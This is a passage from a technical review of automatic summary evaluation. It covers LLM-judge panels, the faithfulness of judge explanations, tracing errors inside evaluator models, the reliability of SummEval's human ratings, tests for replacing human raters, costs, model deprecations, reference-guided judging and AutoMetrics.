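In a follow-up on the Topical-Chat replies, more detailed instructions made scores more stable, especially when combined with step-by-step reasoning. For naturalness, the combination reduced GPT-4o's instability from 0.28 to 0.01 and Llama 4 Maverick's from 0.49 to 0.06. But adding reasoning to the detailed instructions raised GPT-4o mini's instability from 0.21 to 0.47. Rewording a prompt slightly and rescoring the same texts is a simple way to check whether these changes make a model's scores more or less stable.

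### Panels of judges that mark too low

Some developers have two or more copies of a model discuss a text before scoring it, hoping that one will correct the other's mistakes. Song and colleagues tested this on 700 SummEval summaries. One copy had instructions to be strict and to assume that the summary has flaws. The other had instructions to be lenient and give at least a 3 unless the summary clearly fails. After scoring separately, they read each other's scores and reasons and revised their own, four times over. The final score was the average of the two. These results are averages over six models:

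| Set-up | Average score | Typical error (RMSE) | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 4.29 | | |
| Single judge | 3.94 | 0.682 | 0.458 |
| Strict judge alone | 3.67 | 0.884 | 0.447 |
| Strict and lenient judges | 3.83 | 0.813 | 0.409 |
| Same, with scores hidden from each other | 3.67 | 0.994 | 0.368 |
| Two neutral judges | 3.96 | 0.687 | 0.447 |

All the set-ups give lower scores than people do, and the strict and lenient pair gives lower scores than a single judge. The pair's agreed score fell well below the midpoint of the scores the two roles gave on their own, so their opposite leanings did not cancel out. Two neutral judges performed almost exactly like one, so the discussion itself did little harm. Hiding the scores to stop the judges from anchoring on them made matters worse.

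Neutral instructions therefore fix most of the problem, reducing the error from 0.813 to 0.687, but a single judge does slightly better and needs only one reply. Li and Chaturvedi tested a different debate design, with a grader and a critic, and it also had a lower correlation on SummEval than plain G-Eval for five of seven models. For Llama 3.3 70B, however, the correlation rose clearly, from 0.259 to 0.444, much as it did when the model wrote an analysis on its own.

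### Do the explanations give the real reasons?

Many toolkits print a reason next to each score, and developers naturally read it as the cause of the score. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested whether judges' verdicts and explanations depend on the text or on irrelevant hints. In most of their experiments, one language model wrote two paraphrases of the same summary, so neither was really better. Five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters then chose between them and generated an explanation for the choice.

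Only the labels on the two paraphrases changed between versions of the test. One version had no labels. Another labelled one paraphrase as written by a language model and the other with the name of an older summarisation method, and a third swapped these labels. A further version used impressive but meaningless badges. In the last, the judge saw the swapped labels, gave a verdict and then learned the "true" ones.

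With a plain prompt, the judges almost never called the two paraphrases equal, and they changed their verdict in 76% to 85% of cases after the labels changed. The text hadn't changed, so any reasons they gave for the new verdict weren't based on new evidence. Explanations also changed when the verdict didn't. For Mistral-7B, about 43% of these explanations used language that matched the label, compared with 10% or less for three of the other models.

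Asking the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency made them call far more pairs equal, but they still changed 76% to 82% of their verdicts when the labels changed. When Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary with repetition, or rewrote it in a more confident tone, these judges shifted further in its favour than judges given the plain prompt. A list of criteria seems to give judges more ways to justify a preference, since they can mistake padding for completeness and a confident tone for accuracy.

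Their remedy is to make the judge collect evidence before scoring. It writes notes on each criterion, with quotations from the texts, and can't change them afterwards. It then scores the summaries from the notes alone and ranks them by those scores. This reduced the share of verdicts that changed to between 5% and 22%. The shift towards padded or confident summaries, which was 4 to 11 percentage points with the plain prompt, fell to 2 points or less.

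Some of that improvement comes from ties. The new procedure called 82% to 94% of the unlabelled pairs equal, and a judge that calls a pair equal has less reason to change its verdict. A tie is the right answer for two paraphrases, but the test provides less evidence about pairs where one summary is better. Tapwal and colleagues give no confidence intervals. All five judges are small models choosing between two texts, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to GPT-6 or to scores from 1 to 5.

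A model's explanations can still help find faults in its scoring. Shen and colleagues noticed ChatGPT lowering consistency scores because a summary was repetitive, and fluency scores because it left out details. When a model writes its reasons before the score, those reasons can also affect the score. In DimCheck, editing the analysis changed the scores.

### Following an error through the model

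Vasava and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, looked inside Themis and Prometheus, two open models trained to evaluate text, to find out what the models' scores depend on. They had GPT-4o insert one of eight types of error into each news summary. Four types affect readability, such as a wrong tense or a misspelling, and four affect the facts, such as a swapped name, a changed number or date, or an added "not".

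Both evaluators pass a text through 32 layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information between words, and a feed-forward network then processes the information at each word. Vasava and Jiang ran the evaluator on the clean summary and on the damaged one, copied the internal values at one point from the clean run into the damaged run, and checked how far the output returned to normal:

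$$\text{effect} = \frac{X_{\text{patched}} - X_{\text{damaged}}}{X_{\text{clean}} - X_{\text{damaged}}}$$

*X* measures the rating, such as the probability-weighted score. An effect of 1 means the copied values fully restored the clean rating, so this point in the model carries the information about the error. An effect of 0 means they made no difference.

The error first has an effect at the damaged word, in the first few layers. If the error is a wrong name or number, attention in the middle layers then acts at that same word, which is consistent with the model comparing the word with the article. If it is a wrong preposition, the effect spreads to the next two or three words, where the grammar goes wrong. Around layers 13 to 15, attention carries the result to the end of the prompt, where the score will appear, and the later feed-forward networks turn it into a rating.

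The rating forms in the late layers. The probabilities of the digits 1 to 5 stay close to zero until about layer 22 and then rise steeply, at layer 26 in Themis and layer 25 in Prometheus. The steep rise came at the same depth for all eight types of error and for one-sentence BBC summaries.

The rating depends heavily on the kind of error. Themis gave a 2 for a swapped name or an added negation, a 4 for a wrong tense and a 3 for everything else. It would therefore tend to penalise a wrong month, like candidate B's, less than a wrong name and no more than a spelling mistake. Prometheus gave swapped names and added negations a 1, and most other errors a 4. The prompt specifies neither order of severity, so a developer who cares most about dates would have to say so in the prompt and then test whether the scores change.

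These results show that a score can depend on a specific wrong word even when the model writes no reasoning. They don't show how often that happens, because Vasava and Jiang kept only the pairs in which the error changed the rating. Training appears to make ratings more responsive to errors. Llama-3-8B, the general model that Themis was trained from, has a similar internal route from error to score, but it changed its rating in only about 39% of pairs, far less often than Themis did.

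## How far can the human-rating benchmarks be trusted?

SummEval's expert ratings are reliable enough to show that G-Eval tracks human judgement better than ROUGE, but not to distinguish between metrics that perform similarly. They also cover only summaries by systems from 2020 or earlier, and people agree much less about the better summaries that language models write now. The references that ROUGE depends on are also often worse than the summaries it scores.

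### Raters agree less about better summaries

Krippendorff's alpha compares how much raters disagree about the same text with how much two ratings picked at random would differ:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

*D*<sub>o</sub> is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same text, and *D*<sub>e</sub> is the average disagreement between any two ratings in the whole set. For numerical scores, disagreement can be the squared difference between the two ratings.

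Alpha can fall even when raters disagree less. Suppose two people rate four summaries of very different quality, and then four good ones:

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | *D*<sub>o</sub> | *D*<sub>e</sub> | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed summaries | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 2, 1, 5, 4 | 1.00 | 5.71 | 0.825 |
| Good summaries | 4, 5, 4, 5 | 5, 5, 4, 4 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.125 |

The raters differ by a point on every mixed summary but on only two of the good ones. Alpha still falls sharply for the good summaries, because they vary so little that the raters have few differences to agree on.

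Something like this happened when Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, compared summaries by freelance writers with those of Instruct Davinci, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Six annotators judged the same 100 pairs. Alpha was 0.32 when they chose the summary with more facts, but 0.07 when they chose the better one overall. (Liu and colleagues used these judgements in their own test of G-Eval for bias.)

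Individual annotators had stable preferences for one kind of summary or the other, so carelessness isn't the main explanation for their disagreement. One of them had reworded the articles heavily when writing summaries for the study, yet preferred the model's more literal summaries 57% of the time. Averaging such judgements can produce a ranking that no individual reader would agree with. SummEval's experts reached an alpha of 0.71 in their second round, but the summaries they rated varied much more in quality.

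### The ceiling on any correlation

Noise in the human ratings limits how well any metric can correlate with them. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics*, an analysis of SummEval using methods from educational testing, give the rule:

$$r_{XY} \le \sqrt{\rho_X \, \rho_Y}$$

Here *ρ*<sub>X</sub> and *ρ*<sub>Y</sub> are the reliabilities of the metric and the human ratings, meaning the share of variation that reflects real differences. If the human ratings have a reliability of 0.6, a perfect metric with a reliability of 1 can correlate with them at no more than √0.6, or about 0.77. If the metric's own reliability is 0.9, the limit drops to 0.73. The correlation measured in a small sample can exceed the limit by chance.

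Averaging several raters raises the ceiling. If one rating has a reliability of *ρ*, the average of three has a reliability of 3*ρ*/(1 + 2*ρ*), by a standard formula. The table applies this formula to four levels of agreement. It uses the agreement between two raters as the reliability of one rating, which is only roughly right.

| Agreement between single raters | Ceiling, one rater | Ceiling, three averaged |
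|---|---|---|
| 0.07 (model against freelance writers) | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| 0.41 (SummEval experts, first round) | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| 0.74 (SummEval experts, final scores) | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The 0.74 is the average Pearson correlation between SummEval's experts that Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) calculated in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It is probably slightly too high, because it pools all four quality dimensions and the experts could see one another's earlier scores before revising their own. But even the first-round figure gives a ceiling of 0.82, far above G-Eval's correlation of about 0.5, so random noise can't be the main reason G-Eval falls short on SummEval. The ceiling will be lower for consistency, where the experts give most summaries of an article nearly the same score.

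By contrast, a correlation of 0.4 would be close to the best any metric could achieve on comparisons like the one with the freelance writers.

### Do the experts rate four separate qualities?

Ratings have problems besides random noise. Xiao and colleagues also tested whether SummEval's four dimensions measure different things. They applied factor analysis, which estimates the unobserved qualities behind a set of scores, to each summary's 12 ratings, four from each of three experts. A model with four separate qualities fitted the data well, but the estimated correlation between coherence and relevance was 0.86, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for the other pairs.

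Coherence and relevance are different by definition, since a summary can present irrelevant facts in a logical order. Either the experts let their rating of one influence their rating of the other, or the systems in SummEval tended to be good or bad at both. Either way, an evaluator that rates overall quality both times will appear to perform well on both, so SummEval is a weak test of whether an evaluator can distinguish coherence from relevance.

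G-Eval seems to benefit from this. With GPT-4, its average coherence scores for the 17 systems in the analysis had a Kendall correlation of 0.65 with the experts' coherence scores, but 0.75 with both their relevance and their fluency scores. Its own coherence and relevance scores correlated at 0.90. SummaQA, an older metric that checks whether a summary can answer questions about the article, responded only to consistency. Xiao and colleagues consider it the more desirable consistency metric for that reason, although G-Eval agreed slightly better with the experts.

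The same analysis gives a useful comparison between G-Eval and a single expert. These are Kendall correlations for ranking systems:

| | Between pairs of experts | G-Eval with GPT-4 and the experts combined |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.69 to 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Consistency | 0.68 to 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Fluency | 0.40 to 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Relevance | 0.72 to 0.79 | 0.76 |

On three of the four dimensions, G-Eval agrees with the experts about as well as they agree with one another. This comparison somewhat favours G-Eval, because it is measured against the experts' combined scores, which contain less noise than one expert's. Still, two experts' fluency scores correlate at 0.40, so it would be unreasonable to expect much closer agreement from a metric. At that correlation, ties aside, the two experts put about 30% of system pairs in opposite orders.

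### From older systems to newer ones

A metric that ranks older systems well may not rank newer ones well. Zhang and colleagues also collected crowd ratings of CNN/DailyMail summaries from 18 set-ups, which included language models prompted with and without examples and two older summarisers trained on the dataset. They followed SummEval's guidelines but left out fluency because nearly all the language models' summaries were fluent. A metric's fluency correlation on SummEval is therefore of little use to a developer choosing between current models.

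The reference-based metrics ROUGE-L and BERTScore had high system-level Kendall correlations with relevance, at 0.72 and 0.70, but a few very poor systems made ranking easier. Three GPT-3 models without instruction training or examples averaged 1.84, 1.93 and 3.50 for relevance, while the other 15 set-ups scored between 3.85 and 4.60.

ROUGE-L also systematically favoured the two trained summarisers over the language models, even though annotators gave Instruct Davinci a higher relevance score (4.60) than either of them (4.38 and 4.40). The trained systems had learned from CNN/DailyMail's references, so their summaries probably resembled those references more closely. When Zhang and colleagues compared language models only with one another, a lead of more than five ROUGE-L points usually corresponded to better human ratings.

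SummEval can't reveal this kind of error, because it has no instruction-following models to compare with the older systems. Prompt-based evaluators could make the opposite mistake and favour text from other language models. Zhang and colleagues didn't test any of these evaluators, so their results don't show whether G-Eval still has a lead on newer summaries. Shen and colleagues give a reason to doubt that it does, because they found that even within SummEval, ChatGPT became less accurate as the systems it evaluated improved.

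### How much of ROUGE's deficit is the reference's fault?

The standard references are text repurposed from news sites. CNN/DailyMail uses the sites' bullet-point highlights, and XSum uses the bold opening of a BBC story. One CNN/DailyMail reference about a £140,000 handbag calls it a "rare tote" and names the brand, Hermès, only in its last sentence.

Human raters think poorly of these references. Faithfulness here is the share of yes votes, and the other two scores run from 1 to 5:

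| | Faithfulness | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail references | 0.84 | 3.20 | 3.94 |
| Instruct Davinci on CNN/DailyMail | 0.99 | 4.15 | 4.60 |
| XSum references | 0.37 | 4.13 | 3.00 |
| Instruct Davinci on XSum | 0.97 | 4.41 | 4.28 |
| Freelance writers, both sets | 0.93 | 4.39 | 4.26 |

XSum's low faithfulness probably comes from how its makers built it. They removed each article's opening and used it as the reference, so the reference can contain facts that appear nowhere in the remaining text. Giving Instruct Davinci five XSum references as examples also lowered the faithfulness of its own summaries from 0.97 to 0.77.

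A metric that rewards similarity to an unfaithful reference will tend to reward unfaithful summaries. On XSum, ROUGE-L had a system-level Kendall correlation of −0.27 with faithfulness but 0.71 with coherence, on which the references do well. BERTScore matches meanings rather than exact words, but that doesn't make up for an unfaithful reference, and its correlations were almost the same, at −0.23 and 0.70.

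Zhang and colleagues then had the freelance writers summarise 50 articles from each dataset. Using these summaries as the XSum references made ROUGE-L's correlation with faithfulness much more positive. Reference quality may not be the only cause, since the writers' summaries were around 50 words long instead of one sentence, and three writers summarised each article.

Having more references helps with a different problem, which is that one reference captures only one way of wording a summary. In the bridge example, suppose a second editor writes, "Work starting in May will shut the bridge for about six weeks." Measured against this sentence, candidate A, the faithful paraphrase, has a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.64, and candidate B, with the wrong month, has 0.56. If ten extra references all gave these scores, the totals would be:

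| ROUGE-1 F1 | Candidate A (faithful) | Candidate B (wrong month) |
|---|---|---|
| One reference | 0.34 | 0.92 |
| Eleven references, averaged | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Eleven references, best match | 0.64 | 0.92 |

Extra references raise the paraphrase's score, but the false month still has little effect. If scores are averaged across the references, A wins narrowly, and only because B's wording is now unusual among them. If only the best-matching reference counts, B still wins easily. Enough good references could therefore remove much of ROUGE's disadvantage on relevance, but much less of its disadvantage on consistency.

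How well a metric appears to track human judgement depends on how the ratings were collected, as well as on the references. In their 2022 study of system-level correlations, Deutsch and colleagues report 0.45 for ROUGE-1 on SummEval's relevance scores and 0.73 on REALSumm, another set of rated CNN/DailyMail summaries. REALSumm's annotators checked how much of a reference's content each summary contained, which is close to what ROUGE is meant to measure, while SummEval's experts judged relevance against the article. The two sets also include different systems, but ROUGE clearly correlates better with human ratings when the annotators also judge against the reference.

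### Systems with almost the same score

For pairs of systems less than half a ROUGE point apart, ROUGE-1's correlation with human ratings was 0.08 on SummEval, as mentioned earlier, and Deutsch and colleagues found a correlation of 0.0 on REALSumm. A Kendall correlation of 0.08 means that ROUGE-1 puts about 54% of such pairs in the same order as the human ratings, or about 13 of the roughly 24 close pairs in SummEval. Random guessing would get 12 right on average.

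The human ratings add to the uncertainty from having so few pairs. When the researchers drew two random samples of 100 rated articles, the human rankings of the systems from the two samples correlated at only about 0.8 to 0.85. For SummEval's 120 pairs of systems, this means 9 to 12 pairs swap order when the articles change. The metrics' rankings hardly changed once the researchers computed them on all 11,490 test articles. The researchers suggest that future projects collect head-to-head judgements of similar systems rather than more ratings of systems that differ widely.

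It isn't clear that prompt-based evaluators would pass this test. The study covers ROUGE, BERTScore and QAEval, a metric that asks questions based on the reference. The nearest equivalent for prompted models is Shen and colleagues' test on the 11 pairs of systems with the closest human scores, of which ChatGPT and GPT-4 got about 7 right. That is better than ROUGE but not very reassuring. A developer without human ratings also faces a different problem, which is to decide whether a small gap between two systems' evaluator scores means anything.

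Running G-Eval on the full version of the test would also be expensive. Scoring 16 systems on 11,490 articles takes 183,840 ratings per dimension, or about 3.7 million replies at 20 samples per rating.

A cheaper safeguard is to estimate how much a system's average score would vary by chance. Xiao and colleagues use the standard error of measurement:

$$\sigma_E = \sigma_X\sqrt{1-\rho_X}$$

Here *σ*<sub>X</sub> is the standard deviation of the systems' average scores. For METEOR, the word-matching metric, *σ*<sub>X</sub> was 0.38 after rescaling and the reliability across articles was 0.966, which gives an error of 0.07. Xiao and colleagues advise against reading much into a gap between two systems that is smaller than this error. The threshold should be higher, because both systems' scores contain error, which makes the typical error in the gap √2 times as large, or 0.10.

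Another source of error is that G-Eval's scores change when it rates the same summaries again. It was more stable with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5, but some of the language-model metrics had reliability below 0.9, the usual standard for good reliability. Averaging several runs reduces this error.

### When can a model replace a human rater?

A correlation of 0.5 doesn't tell a researcher whether to stop hiring raters. Calderon and colleagues propose the alternative annotator test, or alt-test, which compares the model with individual people:

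1. Set aside one human rater.
2. For each text, check whether the model's score or that rater's score is closer to the remaining raters' scores.
3. Calculate *ρ*<sup>f</sup>, the share of texts on which the model is at least as close, and *ρ*<sup>h</sup>, the share on which the human is. Ties count for both.
4. Test whether *ρ*<sup>f</sup> is significantly greater than *ρ*<sup>h</sup> − *ε*. The allowance *ε* reflects the lower cost of the model and is 0.2 when the humans are experts.
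5. Repeat for every rater. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024, including GPT-4o, on SummEval, and none passed with a plain prompt. When they tested the dimensions separately, most models passed on coherence and relevance but failed on consistency and fluency. With four rated examples in the prompt, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro passed overall. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the examples brought the models' use of the scale closer to the experts'.

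A model can do well on this test by giving the usual score, even if it is poor at recognising quality. Mistral-7B's scores had a Pearson correlation of only 0.12 with the experts', yet they were at least as close as a random expert's in 62% of cases. For GPT-4o, the figures were 0.54 and 48%. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to the imbalance in SummEval's scores. When nearly every summary deserves a 5 for consistency, a model that mostly gives 5s does well, and a more discerning model does worse if it often scores a point too low.

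Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, avoid some of this problem by using alpha, which corrects for chance agreement. They repeatedly draw a random set of texts with three human ratings each, replace one of the three with the model's rating, and recalculate alpha. The model passes if alpha doesn't fall by more than a small margin, with 95% confidence:

$$\alpha_{\text{mixed}} - \alpha_{\text{human}} + 0.1\,(1-\alpha_{\text{human}}) > 0$$

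On their sample of 300 SummEval items, the experts' alpha was 0.60, so the margin was 0.04. Of 11 models, two passed this test and six passed the alt-test with a stricter allowance of 0.1. The table shows eight of them, each with its best prompt:

| Model | Alpha with one expert replaced | AltRA-Test | Alt-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.65 | Pass | Pass |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.61 | Pass | Pass |
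| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.58 | Fail | Fail |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.56 | Fail | Fail |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.56 | Fail | Pass |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.56 | Fail | Pass |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.51 | Fail | Pass |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | Fail | Pass |

Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the panel's agreement. Two of the three pairs in a mixed panel include the model, so an overall alpha of 0.65 implies that Gemini agrees with an expert at roughly 0.68, compared with 0.60 between two experts, assuming the model gives each score about as often as the experts do. By the same calculation, Llama-3.1-8B's agreement with an expert is about 0.45. SummEval has no correct answers to show which test is right, but a test that Llama-3.1-8B passes and GPT-5.6 Terra fails looks too lenient on models that mostly give the most common score.

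Both tests compare the model with the available human raters, so neither can detect an error that the model and the raters share. For example, if three experts and the model all overlook the wrong month in candidate B, the error does not lower their agreement.

Passing the test also means little when the raters barely agree. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a model that answered at random passed in 6% to 12% of runs when the human alpha was between 0.05 and 0.1, and in most runs when it was lower. They recommend using the test only if alpha is at least 0.2. The overall preferences between Instruct Davinci and the freelance writers had an alpha of 0.07, which is too low. About 100 rated texts are often enough for the test, so a developer can run it on current summaries instead of relying on a result from SummEval.

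### Have the models already seen SummEval?

SummEval's summaries and ratings have been public since 2020, so models may have been trained on them. A model that had memorized the ratings could agree with the experts without evaluating the summaries, and its correlation with their ratings would overstate how well it rates new summaries. Calderon and colleagues mention this as a possible limitation of their results but didn't test for it.

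The modest progress on SummEval is weak evidence against wholesale memorisation of its ratings. A model that could recall individual ratings should correlate almost perfectly with them, but most published correlations for recent models are still between 0.4 and 0.6. Partial exposure is harder to rule out. A model might have learned how generously the experts marked or which systems they liked, and either would help it a little. This possibility also leaves some doubt about Gemini 3.1 Pro's result.

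Scoring a second set of summaries with private ratings helps only if the two sets are equally hard, since a lower correlation could otherwise be due to differences in the texts or the raters. A better check would be to collect new ratings, under SummEval's instructions, for summaries of articles published after the model's training ended. Those ratings would also cover the kind of summary people now want to evaluate.

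## When is a reference, or a reference-based metric, still worth using?

ROUGE and BERTScore are still worth using for quick, repeatable checks on one system and for comparison with older papers. Giving a prompt-based evaluator a good reference can also make it agree with people more often, mainly when its backbone model is weak. Besides agreement with people, the choice of metric depends on what a rating costs and whether anyone can reproduce it a year later.

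### What do 1,000 ratings cost?

*SLMJury* gives a simple formula for the cost of a hosted model:

$$C = N\,(\alpha B_{\text{in}} + \beta B_{\text{out}})$$

*N* is the number of ratings, *B*<sub>in</sub> and *B*<sub>out</sub> are the tokens the model reads and writes for each one, and α and β are the prices per input and output token. Suppose a G-Eval prompt contains 300 tokens of instructions, a 1,100-token article and a 100-token summary, and the model replies with a score of about 5 tokens. OpenAI's late-2026 price list, *Flagship models*, puts GPT-6.1 Terra at $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. Rating 1,000 summaries on one quality then costs 1.5 × $1 + 0.005 × $5, or $1.53.

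Models that reason before giving a rating produce more output, so the table assumes 300 output tokens per rating for the two strongest models. The price of Claude Fable 5.2 ($8 and $40) comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Backbone model | Output tokens per rating | 1,000 summaries, one call each | Twenty calls each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 5 | $0.15 | $3.05 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 5 | $1.53 | $30.50 |
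| Claude Fable 5.2 | 300 | $24 | $480 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | $30 | $600 |

Rating all four SummEval dimensions costs four times as much as rating one. Luna and Terra don't need 20 calls because they can return token probabilities with reasoning turned off. GPT-6 Astra can't, so it needs sampling, even though it is the most expensive model to sample.

Twenty replies needn't cost 20 times as much as one. Liu and colleagues requested all 20 in a single call, and OpenAI charges for the prompt only once per call. If the model still offers that setting, this would cost $2.00 at Terra's prices, compared with $30.50 for 20 separate calls. Prompt caching, a discount for sending the same text again soon, would reduce the cost of the separate calls to about $3.80. The original GPT-4 was far more expensive. OpenAI's *Pricing* still listed it at $30 and $60 per million tokens in September 2026, so one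 call per summary would have cost about $45.

*SLMJury* overstates how much a short answer saves. It estimates that a 10-token verdict is nearly 800 times cheaper than 8,192 tokens of reasoning, but it leaves out the cost of reading the prompt. With a 1,500-token prompt and output tokens at five times the input price, the verdict is about 27 times cheaper.

When a model evaluates summaries of long documents, most of the cost comes from processing the source. *Less is More for Long Document Summary Evaluation by LLMs* (2023) extracted the important sentences from the source and had the model judge the summary against only those. This cost less than using the full document and agreed better with human ratings.

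ROUGE has no fee per token, but somebody has to write the references. A freelance writer takes about 15 minutes per summary, according to *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025). At that rate, references for 100 articles would take 25 hours, though they could then be used to evaluate any number of systems. In *AutoMetrics*, Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) timed 48 existing metrics and found that BERTScore took about 2.7 times as long as ROUGE. Both are much faster than 20-sample G-Eval, which took Wu and colleagues 45 hours to rate 1,600 summaries.

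### Repeating a score, and losing the model behind it

ROUGE returns the same score every time for the same texts, references and software settings, whereas a prompted model's scores often vary. When *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had models rate each response ten times at a temperature of 0.7, at least one rating in five differed from that response's most common score. Lowering the temperature or averaging several replies makes the scores steadier, and averaging can also bring them slightly closer to human ratings. Neither method corrects an error that the model makes every time.

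A bigger threat to old scores is that the company withdraws the model. OpenAI is due to shut down GPT-5, GPT-5 nano and o3 on 11 December 2026, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. GPT-5 nano is the default judge in Opik and GPT-4.1 the default in promptfoo, so both toolkits will need new defaults. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires faster action, but it announced the January shutdowns on 14 October, three months ahead.

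Nobody can add to the old scores. If last year's summariser averaged 4.1 for coherence under GPT-4o and this year's averages 3.8 under GPT-6 Luna, the drop may come entirely from the change of judge. Nguyen and Ghose found that two strong models' scores for the same summary differ by about 0.6 points, twice the drop here.

When a scoring model is replaced, a developer who has kept the summaries as well as their scores can rescore last year's summaries with the new model, or at least have both models score a common sample before the old one is withdrawn. With an open-weight model, the developer can keep a copy and go on using it. Running that copy locally also keeps private texts on the developer's own machines.

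### Giving the evaluator a reference

A prompt-based evaluator can read a reference alongside the article. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* by having 11 open models choose the better of two responses that people had also compared. GPT-4o, a stronger model than any of the judges, wrote the references. One of the five datasets was InstruSum, the set of summaries written to specific instructions.

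Their main prompt, RefEval, instructs the judge to check facts against the reference, compare how closely each response matches it, and mark down content that goes beyond it. A second prompt, RefMatch, has the judge decide only which response is more similar to the reference. The table compares these with prompts from LLMBar, an earlier benchmark, which supply a reference but give little guidance on how to use it.

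| Prompt | Accuracy on InstruSum | Average over five datasets |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, no reference | 70.2% | 72.3% |
| LLMBar, reference by the judge itself | 69.5% | 73.3% |
| LLMBar, reference by GPT-4o | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Shi and colleagues, no reference | 71.0% | 73.7% |
| RefMatch | 72.9% | 77.7% |
| RefEval | 74.5% | 79.1% |

Just adding GPT-4o's reference to the LLMBar prompt raised accuracy on summaries by half a point. RefEval gained 3.5 points over the same team's prompt without a reference. Some of that gain may come from RefEval's extra instructions, because its warning against additional content could help a judge that is biased toward padding.

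Weak judges gained the most. Mistral Nemo rose from 63.7% to 73.2% on average and Llama-3-8B from 72.3% to 77.5%, while Llama-3.1-70B barely changed (85.6% to 85.9%) and Qwen2.5-14B fell from 83.3% to 82.4%. The judges also agreed with one another on 81.4% of decisions, up from 76.6%. Stronger models, including GPT-4o, improved when given human-edited references, though Shi and colleagues tested this only on deliberately misleading responses.

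Using a strong model to write references for a weak judge may not make sense, since the strong model could do the judging itself. In *REIFE*, GPT-4o picked the better InstruSum summary 81.3% of the time without a reference, while the weaker judges averaged 74.5% with references written by GPT-4o. Using the strong model only for references makes more sense when one reference serves hundreds of comparisons, or when the texts being judged can't be sent outside the organisation.

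A wrong reference can make a judge less accurate. In *Do Before You Judge* (2025), the judge first answered the question itself and then used its answer as the reference. This helped it spot wrong answers when its own answer was right, but lowered its accuracy when its own answer was wrong, because it could then reject correct answers that differed from its own.

LLM judges don't always follow the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced the correct reference answers to questions with different ones and told the judges to grade by the replacements. The judges often failed to do so when the reference contradicted what they had learned in training. This is useful if the reference is wrong, but a serious problem if the reference contains news from after the model's training.

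Both experiments used questions with definite answers. A summary can be checked against its source article, so the prompt can tell the judge to check facts against the article and treat the reference as only one example of good content. If the reference for the bridge story wrongly said "March", a judge with that instruction would at least have grounds to prefer "May". Without that instruction, a reference with unsupported facts, like many in XSum, could lower the score of a faithful summary. A reference seems most likely to help with relevance, because the article alone doesn't show which facts an editor would keep.

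### Letting human ratings choose the metrics

Ryan and colleagues' AutoMetrics, published in December 2025, doesn't require the developer to choose between ROUGE and a prompted judge. It starts from a description of the task and a small set of human ratings, and builds a combined score in three steps:

1. *Generate.* A language model writes 17 new prompt-based evaluators for the task. Ten score a single criterion and five use a detailed rubric. One includes rated examples, and one has a prompt that the program has optimised.
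2. *Retrieve.* The program adds these to a bank of 48 existing metrics, including ROUGE, BERTScore and UniEval. A search tool and then a language model read a short description of each metric and narrow the pool to 30.
3. *Regress.* The program runs all 30 on the rated texts, keeps the five that best predict the human ratings and combines them with weights.

The weights come from partial least squares, a form of regression that copes with many overlapping predictors and few examples. If *X* holds the metrics' scores, each rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and *y* holds the human ratings, the method looks for the weights *w* that maximise

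$$\text{cov}(Xw,\, y)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert w \rVert = 1$$

Each metric's weight is proportional to its own correlation with the human ratings. Suppose three metrics have correlations of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. Dividing each by √(0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.51 gives weights of 0.78, 0.59 and 0.20. Ordinary regression would also estimate what each metric adds to the others, which is hard to do from 80 texts. The drawback of this simpler rule is that two nearly identical metrics both keep their full weight.

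After refitting on the best five, the program drops any generated evaluator with a negative weight, because generated evaluators are supposed to reward quality. It keeps existing metrics with negative weights, because a metric such as text length can legitimately count against conciseness.

Ryan and colleagues tested the method on five tasks, none of them summarisation. SimpEval, which rates simplified sentences, is the closest. These are Kendall correlations with human feedback, and the prompted methods in the table ran on Qwen3-32B:

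| Method | Simplified sentences | Chat replies | Product descriptions | Code edits | Travel plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best existing metric | 0.246 | 0.327 | 0.193 | 0.138 | 0.074 |
| MetaMetrics (existing metrics combined) | 0.127 | 0.204 | −0.214 | 0.025 | −0.119 |
| Plain prompted judge | 0.294 | 0.334 | 0.272 | 0.025 | 0.276 |
| AutoMetrics | 0.316 | 0.342 | 0.382 | 0.145 | 0.365 |

AutoMetrics ranks first on every task, but its lead over the plain judge is small on simplified sentences and chat replies. On product descriptions, the plain judge's prompt asked only whether the response was good (1) or bad (0). A G-Eval prompt with a written criterion would have been a stronger baseline. With GPT-4o mini as the backbone, however, AutoMetrics had a correlation of −0.034 on travel plans, against 0.199 for the plain judge. That dataset has only 72 items, so neither figure is reliable.

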